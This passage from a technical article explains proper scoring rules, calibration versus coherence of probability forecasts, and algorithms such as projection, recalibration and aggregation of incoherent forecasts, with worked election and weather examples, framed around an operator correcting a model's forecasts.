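The theorem does not hold for scores that are not proper. Under absolute error, a forecaster who gives each of three candidates 0% receives a penalty of 1 whoever wins, while one who gives each a third receives 1.33. No coherent forecast beats the three zeros in every outcome, because doing so would require giving each candidate more than 50%.

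Later work relaxed the other conditions. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) notes that the result also holds for continuous scores that are not sums over events, and finds the weakest condition that can replace continuity. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which de Finetti's betting and scoring arguments still agree when another proper score replaces squared error.

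### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem implies that the projected forecast is better than the sharpened one, but not that either is better than the original. The original is coherent, so no other forecast dominates it, and the table shows that it has the lowest penalty if Baker or Clark wins. If Baker's and Clark's chances are in the ratio 25 to 15, the projected forecast is better on average than the original only when Adams's chance of winning is above about 66%. Whether sharpening was a good idea therefore depends on the actual chances of each outcome, which coherence doesn't determine.

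The guarantee also does not cover any single question. If Adams wins, projection lowers the penalty on the Adams question by 0.0314 but raises it by 0.0160 on the Baker question and 0.0075 on the Clark question, which leaves the guaranteed total reduction of 0.0079. A benchmark that scored only the Adams question would show the penalty rising by 0.0714 whenever Adams lost. On that question alone, moving from 0.669 to 0.720 lowers the average penalty only if Adams's chance of winning is above the midpoint, 0.694. If the pointwise map was right about Adams and 66.9% of such candidates win, projection raises the average penalty on that question.

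This matters for an assistant because most users ask about only one candidate. The total penalty across the three questions falls, but a user who asked about Adams may have received a worse forecast.

The dominating forecast also depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If Adams wins, the total penalty over the three yes/no questions is 0.590 for the sharpened forecast and 0.632 for the projected one, so the projection does worse. Predd and colleagues handle other scores by replacing squared distance with a measure of distance derived from the score, called a Bregman divergence. For the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent forecast adds the same amount, here 0.396, to all three log-odds. The result is 0.750, 0.181 and 0.069, and its penalty is 0.031 lower than the sharpened forecast's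 whoever wins. This adjustment has the same form as an intercept in Platt scaling, except that the operator would have to choose a new intercept for each election, and only after seeing all three answers.

Projection can make calibration worse. Kato's predictor, which was always right about an event but gave its negation 50% every time, was perfectly calibrated on both questions. Projection turns its 100/50 forecasts into 75/25 and its 0/50 forecasts into 25/75. The summed Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.125, as the theorem implies. But calibration error rises from zero to 25 points, because events that now get 75% always happen and those that get 25% never do.

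### What a pointwise map can improve

A breakdown of the Brier score explains how a forecast can become more accurate and less calibrated at once. Let $p$ be the stated probability and $y$ the outcome. Let $r$ be the frequency of the event among all cases with the same stated probability, and $q$ its probability given everything the model had to go on. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that

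$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-r)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-q)^2\big]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

and derive a similar identity for every proper score. The first term on the right is the calibration error, squared and averaged. The second, which they call the grouping term, measures the information lost when the model reduces all its evidence to one number. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model used its evidence perfectly.

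A pointwise map gives the same new number to all cases that had the same old one, so it can't separate them. The best such map replaces each $p$ with $r$, which reduces the first term to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If a map gives different old numbers the same new one, the grouping term can increase.

In the earlier example of 100 forecasts, 75% of the events given 90% happened, as did 65% of those given 60%. The Brier score is 0.218, of which miscalibration accounts for 0.0145. A perfect map would change 90% to 75% and 60% to 65%, reducing the score to 0.2035, the lowest any pointwise map could achieve.

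The grouping term can be much larger than the calibration term. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model attaches a confidence of 0.9 to all its answers. The model is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering every confidence to 0.8 makes the model perfectly calibrated but reduces the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, and a checker that recognized the minutes-and-hours questions could remove it.

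Projection can reduce the grouping loss because it uses the answers to other questions. Kato's predictor gives the negated event 50% every time, so that answer carries no information about the outcome. All of its 0.25 penalty is grouping loss, which recalibrating the negated answers cannot reduce. Projection also uses the predictor's answers about the event itself, and this brings the grouping loss to zero. The remaining penalty of 0.125 is all calibration error, which a pointwise map can remove by changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%. That map is symmetric about 50%, so the answers stay coherent. Real forecasts will seldom be this simple, but the example shows that a coherence step and a recalibration step can fix different errors.

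### Conditioning every answer on the same information

Calibration and coherence don't conflict for a forecaster who uses the evidence perfectly, giving each event its true probability conditional on everything in the input (the $q$ of the formula). For any one input, these probabilities all come from a single conditional distribution, so they are coherent. They are also calibrated. Whenever the forecaster says 70%, the event's chance given the input is 70%, so about 70% of those events happen.

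A forecaster can be both calibrated and coherent without having all the evidence, as long as every answer rests on the same information. For example, a forecaster who knew only which party each of the three candidates belonged to could be both, provided that the answer about each candidate took all three parties into account.

van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, describes what happens otherwise. Asked about the chance of precipitation in Toronto today, someone consults an almanac and finds that it falls on about one day in five. Asked about snow, the same person looks outside, sees a cold, overcast December day and answers one in three. Both frequencies may be correct for the days they describe. But snow is a form of precipitation and can't be more probable than precipitation.

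Pointwise recalibration involves the same mistake, even when the map is perfect. It replaces Adams's 60% with the share of past events given 60% that happened, and Baker's 25% with the share of past events given 25% that happened. Each new number is based on a different group of cases and doesn't account for the other answer. To use the same information for both, the operator would have to find past elections in which the model gave the three candidates 60%, 25% and 15%, and count how often the candidate with each probability won. This is the joint calibration described earlier.

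Few operators will have enough resolved elections to do this. If a model answers in steps of 5 points, a pointwise map needs frequencies for 21 possible answers. A map on triples needs them for the 231 triples that sum to 100%, or for 9,261 triples if the answers need not be coherent.

### Calibrated questions have coherent averages

Kato's lemma is that if the answers to each question are calibrated, the average answers are coherent. This holds because calibrated answers to a question average to the frequency of the event, and the frequencies of related events come from one distribution.

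For sharpened partitions, the lemma also gives a minimum calibration error, which can be calculated without outcome data. Suppose an operator sharpens forecasts for many three-way elections like the one in the example, and the totals average 84.6%. The average answers then fall short of the true frequencies by 15.4 points in total, so the calibration errors of the three questions must average at least 5.1 points, and at least one must be that large. With ten equally likely candidates, where sharpening lowered the total to 22%, the minimum average error is 7.8 points.

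The minimum applies to questions taken separately, and pooling them can hide it. If the operator also asks whether each candidate will lose, those answers are too high by the same amounts that the original answers are too low, because the map is symmetric. The average answer over all six questions is then 50%, and half of the statements come true. Kato warns that a bound on the average error per question is not in general a bound on the calibration error of the pooled answers. An operator who checks only the pooled answers can therefore wrongly conclude that sharpening has worked.

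The lemma doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Kato proves that incoherence alone can never show that a particular question is miscalibrated, because the error could always lie in the other answers. If a model gives 80% to an event and 80% to its negation, one answer may be exactly right. Projection would lower both to 50%, and in the election it raised all three candidates' probabilities equally. It makes these changes because they are the smallest that restore coherence, but the data don't show that the error was evenly spread.

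The size of the incoherence is also a poor guide to the size of the calibration error. In another of Kato's examples, the answers for an event and its negation are 0% and 50%, 100% and 50%, 0% and 75%, or 100% and 25%, each a quarter of the time. Both answers average 50%, so the averages are coherent. The average distance of the pairs from the coherent set is 3/16, but the calibration error may be only a third of that.

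Suppose the answers about the event are always right. Then the negation always happens when it is given a probability of 75% and never happens when it is given 25%, so these answers are off by 25 points. The 50% answers are calibrated, because the negation happens in half of those cases. Half of the answers about the negation are therefore off by 25 points and none of the answers about the event are, so the average error across both sets is 1/16. Someone who reported the 3/16 as miscalibration would claim three times as much as can be proved from the answers.

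A small change in the answers can also destroy this kind of perfect calibration. Suppose the predictor that always gives the negation 50% instead gives it 49% when the event gets 0%, and 51% when the event gets 100%. Each answer about the negation now occurs with only one answer about the event. Kato shows that the average calibration error of the two questions must then be at least 25.5 points, whatever the outcomes are. Rounding the answers to the nearest 10% would bring that minimum back to zero, so how calibrated an incoherent forecaster looks can depend on how finely the researcher divides the answers.

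### Can a coherent forecaster have reason to recalibrate?

Dawid considers a weather forecaster who learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next. The forecaster has one coherent distribution over everything that might happen, and each forecast is a conditional probability given the record so far. A test set can be chosen by any rule that decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known. Dawid proves that the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast will match the frequency of rain over a long enough test set. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each day's expected error is zero given the record so far, so the errors can't keep accumulating in one direction. If the test set is the days with forecasts near 30%, the forecaster must be certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run.

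A coherent forecaster therefore can't adjust a forecast afterwards to correct for a bad record. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days to which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster knew this when settling on 30% for tomorrow, so that forecast already reflects the record. Changing it to 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information.

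But Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a theory of rational belief should not force them to assign that possibility zero probability. He concluded that they should treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would a statistical system, and modify or replace them when their record becomes poor. He admitted that this incoherent process is not guaranteed to produce better forecasts. He saw no dilemma for systems that people have built, such as a medical diagnosis program, because their users never assumed they were infallible. An assistant is such a system, so Dawid's theorem gives its operator no reason to leave its miscalibration uncorrected.

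The incoherence in Dawid's argument also differs from that of the election forecast. The forecaster's new distribution conflicts with the old one it replaces, but the new distribution can itself be coherent, with probabilities for three candidates that sum to 100%. The pointwise map instead produces contradictions between answers given at the same time, and Dawid's defence of recalibration doesn't justify those.

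In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane argued that the theorem doesn't count against coherence. He considered coherence a very mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day satisfies it. He also argued that no human could specify a full distribution, because that would mean working out in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including future discoveries in meteorology. He added that a theorem about the infinite long run doesn't establish which finite record should count as proof of miscalibration.

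*The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as a standard for judging the probability of any particular event. It redefines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, which makes every coherent set of opinions well calibrated. Calibration in this sense can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. An operator still needs outcome data to tell whether a model's 60% should have been 85%.

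Van Fraassen defended calibration and argued that coherence follows from aiming at it. On his account, an opinion is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. For de Finetti, a bettor is vindicated by not losing money, which incoherent prices make impossible. Van Fraassen instead counts a forecaster as vindicated when the stated probabilities match the frequencies. He argues that this is possible exactly when the forecaster's opinions obey the rules of probability.

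*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* derives the addition rule more simply. It calls a set of forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose a calibrated set includes forecasts for "Adams wins" and "Baker wins", and we replace these two with one forecast for "Adams or Baker wins". The number of events that happen stays the same, so the new set is calibrated only if the combined forecast equals the sum of the two it replaced.

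Calibration on a single pooled set is too weak for these arguments, as van Fraassen's own example shows. On each of 100 days, a forecaster gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it snows on 50 days and it hails on another 10. Of the 200 statements given 30%, 60 came true, and of the 100 given 50%, 50 came true. The pooled record is therefore perfectly calibrated, and a recalibration map fitted to it would change nothing. Yet the forecasts are incoherent every day, because "rain, snow or hail" gets a lower probability than "rain or snow".

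A calibration curve can mislead in the opposite direction when many questions depend on one event. Suppose an operator fits a map to 100 questions that the model answered with 60%, and 80 of them can come true only if Adams wins. If Adams loses, at most 20 of the 100 statements are true, and the fitted map will lower every future 60% to 20% or less, even though the 80 questions amount to little more than one observation. To avoid this, the operator has to account for the logical connections between questions when fitting the map, even if the map itself will ignore them.

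A good calibration record is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* recounts Schervish's 1985 result that no fixed algorithm can guarantee calibration on every sequence of events. In 1998, Foster and Vohra found that an algorithm can come close with high probability by randomizing its forecasts. But such methods often end up forecasting base rates, which tell users little about particular cases.

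Rewarding calibration over short runs gives forecasters a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster knows that, of ten independent events, five have a 90% chance and five a 10% chance. Honest forecasts have an expected squared calibration error of 0.018, because the observed frequencies in groups of only five events will differ from 90% and 10% by chance. Forecasting 50% for all ten lowers the expected error to 0.009, since chance deviations average out better over ten events than over five. But it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.25. An operator who chooses between recalibration maps by their calibration error on a small sample creates the same incentive, and can avoid it by choosing the map with the best Brier or logarithmic score on held-out data.

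## Algorithms that restore coherence

With three candidates, projection only has to divide the missing percentage points equally among them. Projection is harder with dozens of overlapping events, and harder still when several forecasters, or several runs of one model, answer the same question differently.

### The coherent approximation principle

In 2006 Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle, a general method that takes a panel of judges' probabilities for various events and finds the coherent probabilities closest to them. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) attributes the method to a principle of "minimal mutilation". Osherson, Lane and colleagues had already applied the idea in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, to individual students who estimated the chances of weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but each student's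 were close to a coherent set.

If judge $i$ gives the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ to event $E_{ij}$, the principle chooses new probabilities $p_{ij}$ that solve

$$\min \sum_i \sum_j (p_{ij} - \hat p_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to the } p_{ij} \text{ being coherent.}$$

An event that several judges assessed gets a single new probability. Suppose two judges answer overlapping questions about Adams and taxes:

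| | Adams wins | Taxes fall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.60 | no answer | 0.55 |
| Second judge | 0.20 | 0.70 | no answer |
| Average of the answers given | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Coherent approximation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Each judge is coherent, but the average probability of "both" is higher than that of an Adams win. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* explains that simple averaging works only if every expert is coherent and answers every question.

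To find the last row, call the three new probabilities $a$, $t$ and $c$. They must satisfy $c \ge 0$, $c \le a$, $c \le t$ and $c \ge a + t - 1$. The averages would minimize the squared changes, but they violate $c \le a$, so the solution must have $c = a$. Nothing forces $t$ to move from 0.70. That leaves

$$(a-0.60)^2 + (a-0.20)^2 + (a-0.55)^2,$$

which is smallest at the mean of the three numbers, 0.45. The other conditions then hold as well. The result is closer to 0.40 than to 0.55 because two judges assessed Adams's chances and only one assessed the conjunction.

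Because the repaired numbers give "Adams wins" and "both" the same probability, they also imply that taxes are certain to fall if Adams wins. The first judge's answers put that chance at 92%, and the second judge's left it open. Every method that picks the nearest coherent list has this side effect when the answers violate an inequality, because the nearest point then lies on the boundary of the coherent set.

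### Projecting onto small groups of questions

The exact solution requires a probability for every atom, and $n$ yes/no propositions can have $2^n$ atoms. Ten propositions can have 1,024, and thirty can have more than a billion. No encoding avoids this in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. A list that gives 100% to each of several statements is coherent only if all the statements can be true together. A method that always checked coherence quickly could therefore also quickly solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a computationally hard problem.

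Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, make the task manageable by requiring coherence only within groups of related events. Most questions involve only two or three propositions, so the groups can be small. Their algorithm groups each event with its negation, and each conjunction or disjunction with its two parts. It projects the answers in one group onto that group's coherent set, carries the updated numbers into the next group, and repeats the cycle until the numbers converge.

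Suppose a model gives Adams a 40% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, but a 60% chance of both winning and cutting taxes. The first projection moves the win and the conjunction to 50% each. The win and the loss now sum to 90%, so the next projection raises them to 55% and 45%. The conjunction, still at 50%, is now less likely than the win, so the algorithm stops.

Each step keeps the accuracy guarantee of full projection. The true outcome always satisfies every group's rules, so projecting the forecasts onto any group cannot move them further from the outcome. The total Brier penalty therefore never rises, and an operator can stop after any step without losing accuracy.

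However, the algorithm may not reach the nearest coherent list. In this example, that list is 53.3% for a win, 46.7% for a loss and 53.3% for the conjunction. The algorithm would have reached it if it had started with the negation. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm removes this dependence on order by keeping track of earlier corrections.

The result may still be incoherent. The earlier forecast of 50% for each of three events and 0% for any two together satisfies the rules within each group containing one conjunction and its parts, so the algorithm would not change it. With larger groups, the algorithm detects more such cases, but each projection takes longer.

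In practice, the approximation was fast and lost little accuracy. The largest of the five data sets that Predd and colleagues tested had 1,598 forecasts built from 30 basic events. Their method took about ten seconds on a computer of the time, while Osherson and Vardi's simulated-annealing method took several hours. Repairing each judge's answers separately gave an average Brier score of 0.273, compared with 0.272 for exact projection.

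### Choosing a distance

Squared error is one way to measure which coherent list is nearest. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes/no event, the divergence between a coherent probability $p$ and a stated probability $q$ is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra logarithmic penalty that someone who states $q$ should expect if the true probability is $p$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different measure. The generalized KL divergence counts only the probability that each event happens, and *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* shows that using it to restore coherence on a partition means dividing each probability by their total.

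The choice of method matters most when the answers are badly incoherent. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider three events of which exactly one will occur, with stated probabilities of 10%, 60% and 99%. The table shows their two results, along with the results of minimizing squared error and of dividing each probability by the total.

| Distance | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
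|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| Generalized divergence (divide by the total) | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Yes/no divergence | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Yes/no divergence, swapped | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Squared error penalizes a fall from 10% to 0% the same as a fall from 60% to 50%. Taking 23 points from every event would push the 10% event below zero, so the projection sets it to zero and takes the rest from the other two. An assistant using this method would call an event impossible after its model had given it a 10% chance. The yes/no divergence avoids zeros, but it heavily penalizes moving away from 99%. It therefore works well if the model's extreme answers are its most reliable, and badly if the 99% was the mistake.

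Minimizing squared error gives the most likely coherent list if each stated probability is a coherent one plus independent random noise of the same size. Minimizing the swapped divergence gives the most likely coherent list if each stated probability is the frequency of an event in a known number of independent trials. The errors from a pointwise map fit neither assumption, because sharpening a coherent three-way forecast always lowers the sum of its probabilities.

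The domination theorem requires the distance to match the score, so it is safer to use squared error when the Brier score matters and the yes/no divergence when the logarithmic score does. The swapped version has no such guarantee. Dividing the sharpened election forecast by its total gives Adams 79.1%, compared with 72.0% under squared error and 75.0% under the yes/no divergence.

### Repairing first or averaging first

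When several forecasters are incoherent, an operator could make each one's probabilities coherent and then average them, average first and then make the result coherent, or look for the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the forecasts taken together. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* when these three methods give the same answer.

In his example, two epidemiologists estimate whether the next flu pandemic will occur in a given year. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no, while Benito gives 20% to yes and 60% to no. Repair with squared error moves Amira to 70/30 and Benito to 30/70, which average to 50/50 with equal weights. Averaging first gives 35/35, and repair then raises this to the same 50/50.

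When the operator divides by the total instead, the order of repairing and averaging matters. Repairing each person's answers first gives 83% for Amira and 25% for Benito, which average to 54%. Averaging first still gives 35% for each answer, which becomes 50% after division. Benito's answers add up to 80% and Amira's to only 60%, so averaging first gives Benito more influence. With geometric averages (the square root of the two probabilities' product), the result is 56% in either order, once the averages are divided by their total.

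Pettigrew proves that, within the broad family of distances that correspond to proper scores, only squared error makes all three procedures agree with ordinary averaging, and only the generalized divergence makes them agree with geometric averaging. When the propositions do not form a partition, however, combining the generalized divergence with geometric averaging can give different answers depending on the method. For example, suppose two coherent forecasters assess the probability of a pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in either year. The pooled probability of a pandemic in either year is 74.3% by one natural method and 72.8% by another. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to prefer squared error and ordinary averages.

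But the agreement for incoherent forecasters depends on coherence being an equation, such as a total of 100%. With inequalities, the order of repairing and averaging can change the result, even for squared error. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote and a 40% chance of winning by at least 1%, while another gives 20% and 60%. Repairing first changes the first pair to 50% and 50%, so the average is 35% and 55%. Averaging first gives 40% and 50%, which needs no repair. Finding the list closest to both forecasters also gives 40% and 50%, because a list's total squared distance from the two forecasts depends only on its distance from their average.

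An operator who samples a model's answers several times must also choose whether to average them before or after projection. Averaging first looks better, since random variation between samples can cancel out before projection adjusts for it. How to pool forecasters who answered different questions remains contested. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that four existing proposals don't work.

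### The faces of the coherent set

An operator may also want to know which answers conflict. Hess and Levine describe the coherent set by its facets, the flat faces that bound it. For the events "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the set is a tetrahedron. Its corners are the four possible kinds of weather, and its faces correspond to four rules:

- "warm and rainy" has a probability of at least 0;
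- it is no more probable than "warm";
- it is no more probable than "rainy";
- the probabilities of "warm" and "rainy" add up to at most 1 plus the probability of "warm and rainy".

Every face corresponds to a bet that cannot lose. Someone who buys a \$1 ticket on "warm" and sells one on "warm and rainy" receives \$1 on a warm, dry day and nothing otherwise, so the combination can't have a negative price. Hess and Levine prove that once a bookmaker drops events whose probabilities follow from the others by addition, checking one such bet per face is enough, and no shorter list of these checks would be enough.

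Suppose a model gives 70% to "warm", 60% to "rainy" and 20% to both. These answers pass the first three checks and fail the last by 10 points. A bettor could sell the model tickets on "warm" and "rainy" for \$1.30 and buy one on both for 20 cents, keeping \$1.10 and never owing more than \$1. Squared-error projection repairs the answers by moving each of them by a third of the violation, to 66.7%, 56.7% and 23.3%.

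Hess and Levine also propose using the distance to the coherent set to look for beliefs inside a language model. They build on a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains a probe, a simple function that reads a probability from the model's internal activations, without telling the probe which statements are true. If the probe gives $q$ to a statement and $q'$ to its negation, training minimizes

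$$(q + q' - 1)^2 + \min(q, q')^2.$$

The first term penalizes incoherence, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Hess and Levine would replace the first term with the distance from coherence across many related statements, phrasings and layers of the model. On their account, a distance near zero would be a reason to say that the model has beliefs about those statements. A large distance would mean either that it has none or that the probes missed them. Coherence alone could not show that a probe had found the model's beliefs, because a probe that tracked a fictional character's beliefs could be just as coherent.

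### Forecasts that have to add up

Statisticians have a parallel problem with quantities. If an agency forecasts tourist trips separately for each region and for the whole country, the regional figures will rarely add up to the national one. Reconciliation adjusts them until they do. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, write the usual method as

$$\tilde y = \hat y - W A^\top (A W A^\top)^{-1} (A\hat y - b).$$

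Coherent forecasts $y$ must satisfy the required sums, $Ay = b$, so $A\hat y - b$ is the amount by which the original forecasts $\hat y$ miss those sums. The matrix $W$ determines how much of the correction each forecast receives. Equal weights give ordinary projection. A common alternative sets $W$ to the estimated covariance of the forecast errors, so that less reliable forecasts change more.

In one example, two stores forecast sales of 40 and 60 units, but management says the total will be 85. Equal weights lower each forecast by 7.5 units, to 32.5 and 52.5. If the forecasts have variances of 400 and 100, adjusting them in proportion to variance lowers the first by 12 units and the second by 3, to 28 and 57.

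The accuracy guarantee also carries over. Kato notes that projecting onto the set of forecasts that add up never increases squared error, whatever the outcome. With unequal weights, the guarantee applies to squared error with matching weights. But the formula handles only equations, so it doesn't prevent negative probabilities. Applied to the stated probabilities of 10%, 60% and 99%, it would give the first event −13%.

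Requiring forecasts to add up also doesn't determine what each one should be. Hu and Kang list six defensible ways to make the two stores' forecasts sum to 85 units. All six pass a coherence check, but they assign the first store anywhere from 27.5 to 51.1 units. If the forecasts are used as stock levels and shortages cost more than surpluses, the worst of the six has an expected cost 61% above the best.

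Some correct reports should not add up. A store's 95th percentile is the sales figure it has a 95% chance of not exceeding. For these two stores, the 95th percentiles sum to 154.9 units. If their sales are independent, the 95th percentile of the total is only 140.7, because the stores are unlikely to have exceptional days at the same time. For continuous quantities, Hu and Kang show that percentiles add up at every level only if the quantities always rise and fall together. They also prove that for any percentile except the median, no linear reconciliation rule always gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the percentiles are read off.

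Hu and Kang forecast Australian tourism for 76 regions and calculated the national 95th percentile in two ways, by summing the regions before taking the percentile and by summing the regional percentiles. The typical difference was 1.6 times the width of the national 90% interval. So when an assistant gives cautious upper limits for each store and for the total, the store limits should not sum to the total's limit, and forcing them to would make them wrong. Event probabilities don't have this problem, because each is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1, and the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means.

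Conditional probabilities need separate handling because the multiplication rule isn't linear. Suppose one forecaster gives Adams a 20% chance of winning, a 20% chance of cutting taxes if he wins, and so a 4% chance of doing both. Another gives 80%, 80% and 64%. Each forecast is coherent, but their averages of 50%, 50% and 34% are not, because 50% of 50% is 25%. An operator can avoid this by repairing the probabilities of "Adams wins" and "Adams wins and cuts taxes", then dividing the second by the first to get the conditional probability.

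### Known relations and weights

All these methods need someone to supply the logical relations. If a fourth candidate has a real chance, the sharpened total of 84.6% for the other three may be about right, and raising it to 100% by projection would give them the fourth candidate's share. An assistant that receives only one question also has no related answers to compare its own with, so it has to produce them itself, as the ArbitrageForecaster method does before adjusting its forecasts.

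The operator must also decide which numbers to trust. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* argues for giving more weight to more credible judges. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* bases the weights on each forecaster's own incoherence. These weights can help the operator choose between models, but they can't identify which of one model's contradictory answers is wrong. The operator needs other evidence for that, such as the model's record on each type of question or how much its answers vary between samples.

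Even with equal weights, the result depends on which questions the operator includes. Projection raised Adams from 66.9% to 72.0% when the set contained one question about each candidate. If the set also contains "Will Adams lose?", with the matching answer of 33.1%, projection raises Adams only to 70.0%. The extra answer adds no information, but it makes the projection count any change in Adams's probability twice. Hess and Levine propose distances that don't change when a coherent expert restates the same information. Their method compares everything that follows from an expert's answers and gives each expert a fixed total weight.

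### Recalibrating before or after projection

If an operator projects first and then recalibrates with a pointwise map, the final answers can be incoherent again, because only the identity map preserves addition. Recalibrating first and then projecting always produces coherent answers, but the projection may undo some of the calibration.

For example, suppose a model forecasts equal numbers of two-way and three-way elections. It always gives the favourite 60%, leaving 40% for the rival in a two-way race and 20% for each rival in a three-way race. Favourites actually win 70% of the two-way races and 80% of the three-way races, and the three-way rivals win 10% each. Across all the races, 75% of the candidates given 60% win, so a perfect pointwise recalibration map changes 60% to 75%, 40% to 30% and 20% to 10%.

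| Forecasts | Two-way race | Three-way race | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 / 40 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 12.0 |
| Recalibrated | 75 / 30 | 75 / 10 / 10 | 0 |
| Recalibrated, then projected | 72.5 / 27.5 | 76.7 / 11.7 / 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Recalibrated, projected, recalibrated again | 70 / 30 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0 |

The original forecasts are coherent, so projecting them first would change nothing, and recalibration would then leave totals of 105% and 95%. Recalibrating first and then projecting gives totals of 100% but leaves the forecasts off by 2.3 points on average, though their Brier score is still better than it was before projection. Kato splits the average gain from projection into a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well the forecasts separate different cases. Here calibration gets worse, but refinement improves by more because projection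 separates the favourites in two-way races from those in three-way races.

The favourites now have different probabilities, 72.5% and 76.7%, so a second pointwise recalibration can correct each to its true value, making the reports both calibrated and coherent.

With unlimited data, alternating between recalibration and projection eventually produces coherent forecasts with as little calibration error as desired, provided the process stops after a projection. A perfect recalibration lowers the average Brier score by exactly the squared calibration error it removes, and a projection lowers it by at least the average squared change it makes. The score can't fall below zero, so the total reduction over all rounds can't exceed the starting score. The calibration error removed in each round and the changes made by projection must therefore both shrink towards zero.

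The guarantee is weak over a few rounds. From a starting score of 0.2, it ensures only that the typical calibration error will be 10 points or less at some point in the first 20 rounds. Real data are also limited. The second map in the example has to send 72.5% to 70% and 76.7% to 80%. A smooth Platt curve would blur that distinction, and a map fitted to a small sample could easily get it wrong. Finally, the result is calibrated over complete elections, so the answers users see may still be miscalibrated if they ask mainly about favourites or about close races.

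Scaling all the options in a race together needs less data. Squaring the original probabilities and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives 69/31 in the two-way races and 82/9/9 in the three-way races. These forecasts are coherent, and their calibration error is 1.0 points, less than half that of recalibrating and projecting once. Fitting only the exponent is enough here because the model's errors in this example have nearly the same form as the correction. Where they don't, an operator can choose the pointwise map's slope and intercept to give the best score after projection instead of before it.

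## Evidence from human forecasters

The theorems guarantee that projection lowers the Brier score of incoherent forecasts, but the size of the gain depends on the forecasters. Researchers have measured how recalibration and projection each affect human forecasts, mostly in separate studies. The recalibration results come largely from tournaments, where many people forecast the same event, while the projection results come from experiments in which each person judges many related events.

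### Why averages are too close to 50%

An average of calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that it tends to be too close to 50%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the cause with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If a second forecaster sees the same flip, their combined forecast should still be 2/3. But if the second forecaster sees a different flip of that coin come up heads, the combined forecast should be 4/5. The average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases.

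With separate flips, the average can also be too high. A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and answers 0. If the other sees heads and answers 2/3, the average is 1/3, but the right answer is still 0. Averaging nevertheless lowers the expected Brier score from 0.167 for one forecaster to 0.139. Changing an average of 2/3 to 4/5 and an average of 1/3 to 0 lowers it to 0.100, the best possible score with two flips.

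In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for pushing averaged forecasts away from 50%. First, each forecaster hedges because other people may know more, and the average keeps this hedging even though the group as a whole has more information than any member. Second, someone whose best estimate is 95% can err upward by only 5 points but downward by much more, so careless errors near the ends of the scale pull the average toward the middle.

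Extremizing reverses this pull. A common method averages the log-odds of the $N$ forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor $a$ greater than 1:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p') = \frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{logit}(p_i).$$

This is Platt scaling of the average, with slope $a$ and no intercept. Satopää and others used logistic regression to derive such a method in 2014. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the analyst must choose an extra quantity, the factor, and that a value that suits past questions may not suit future ones.

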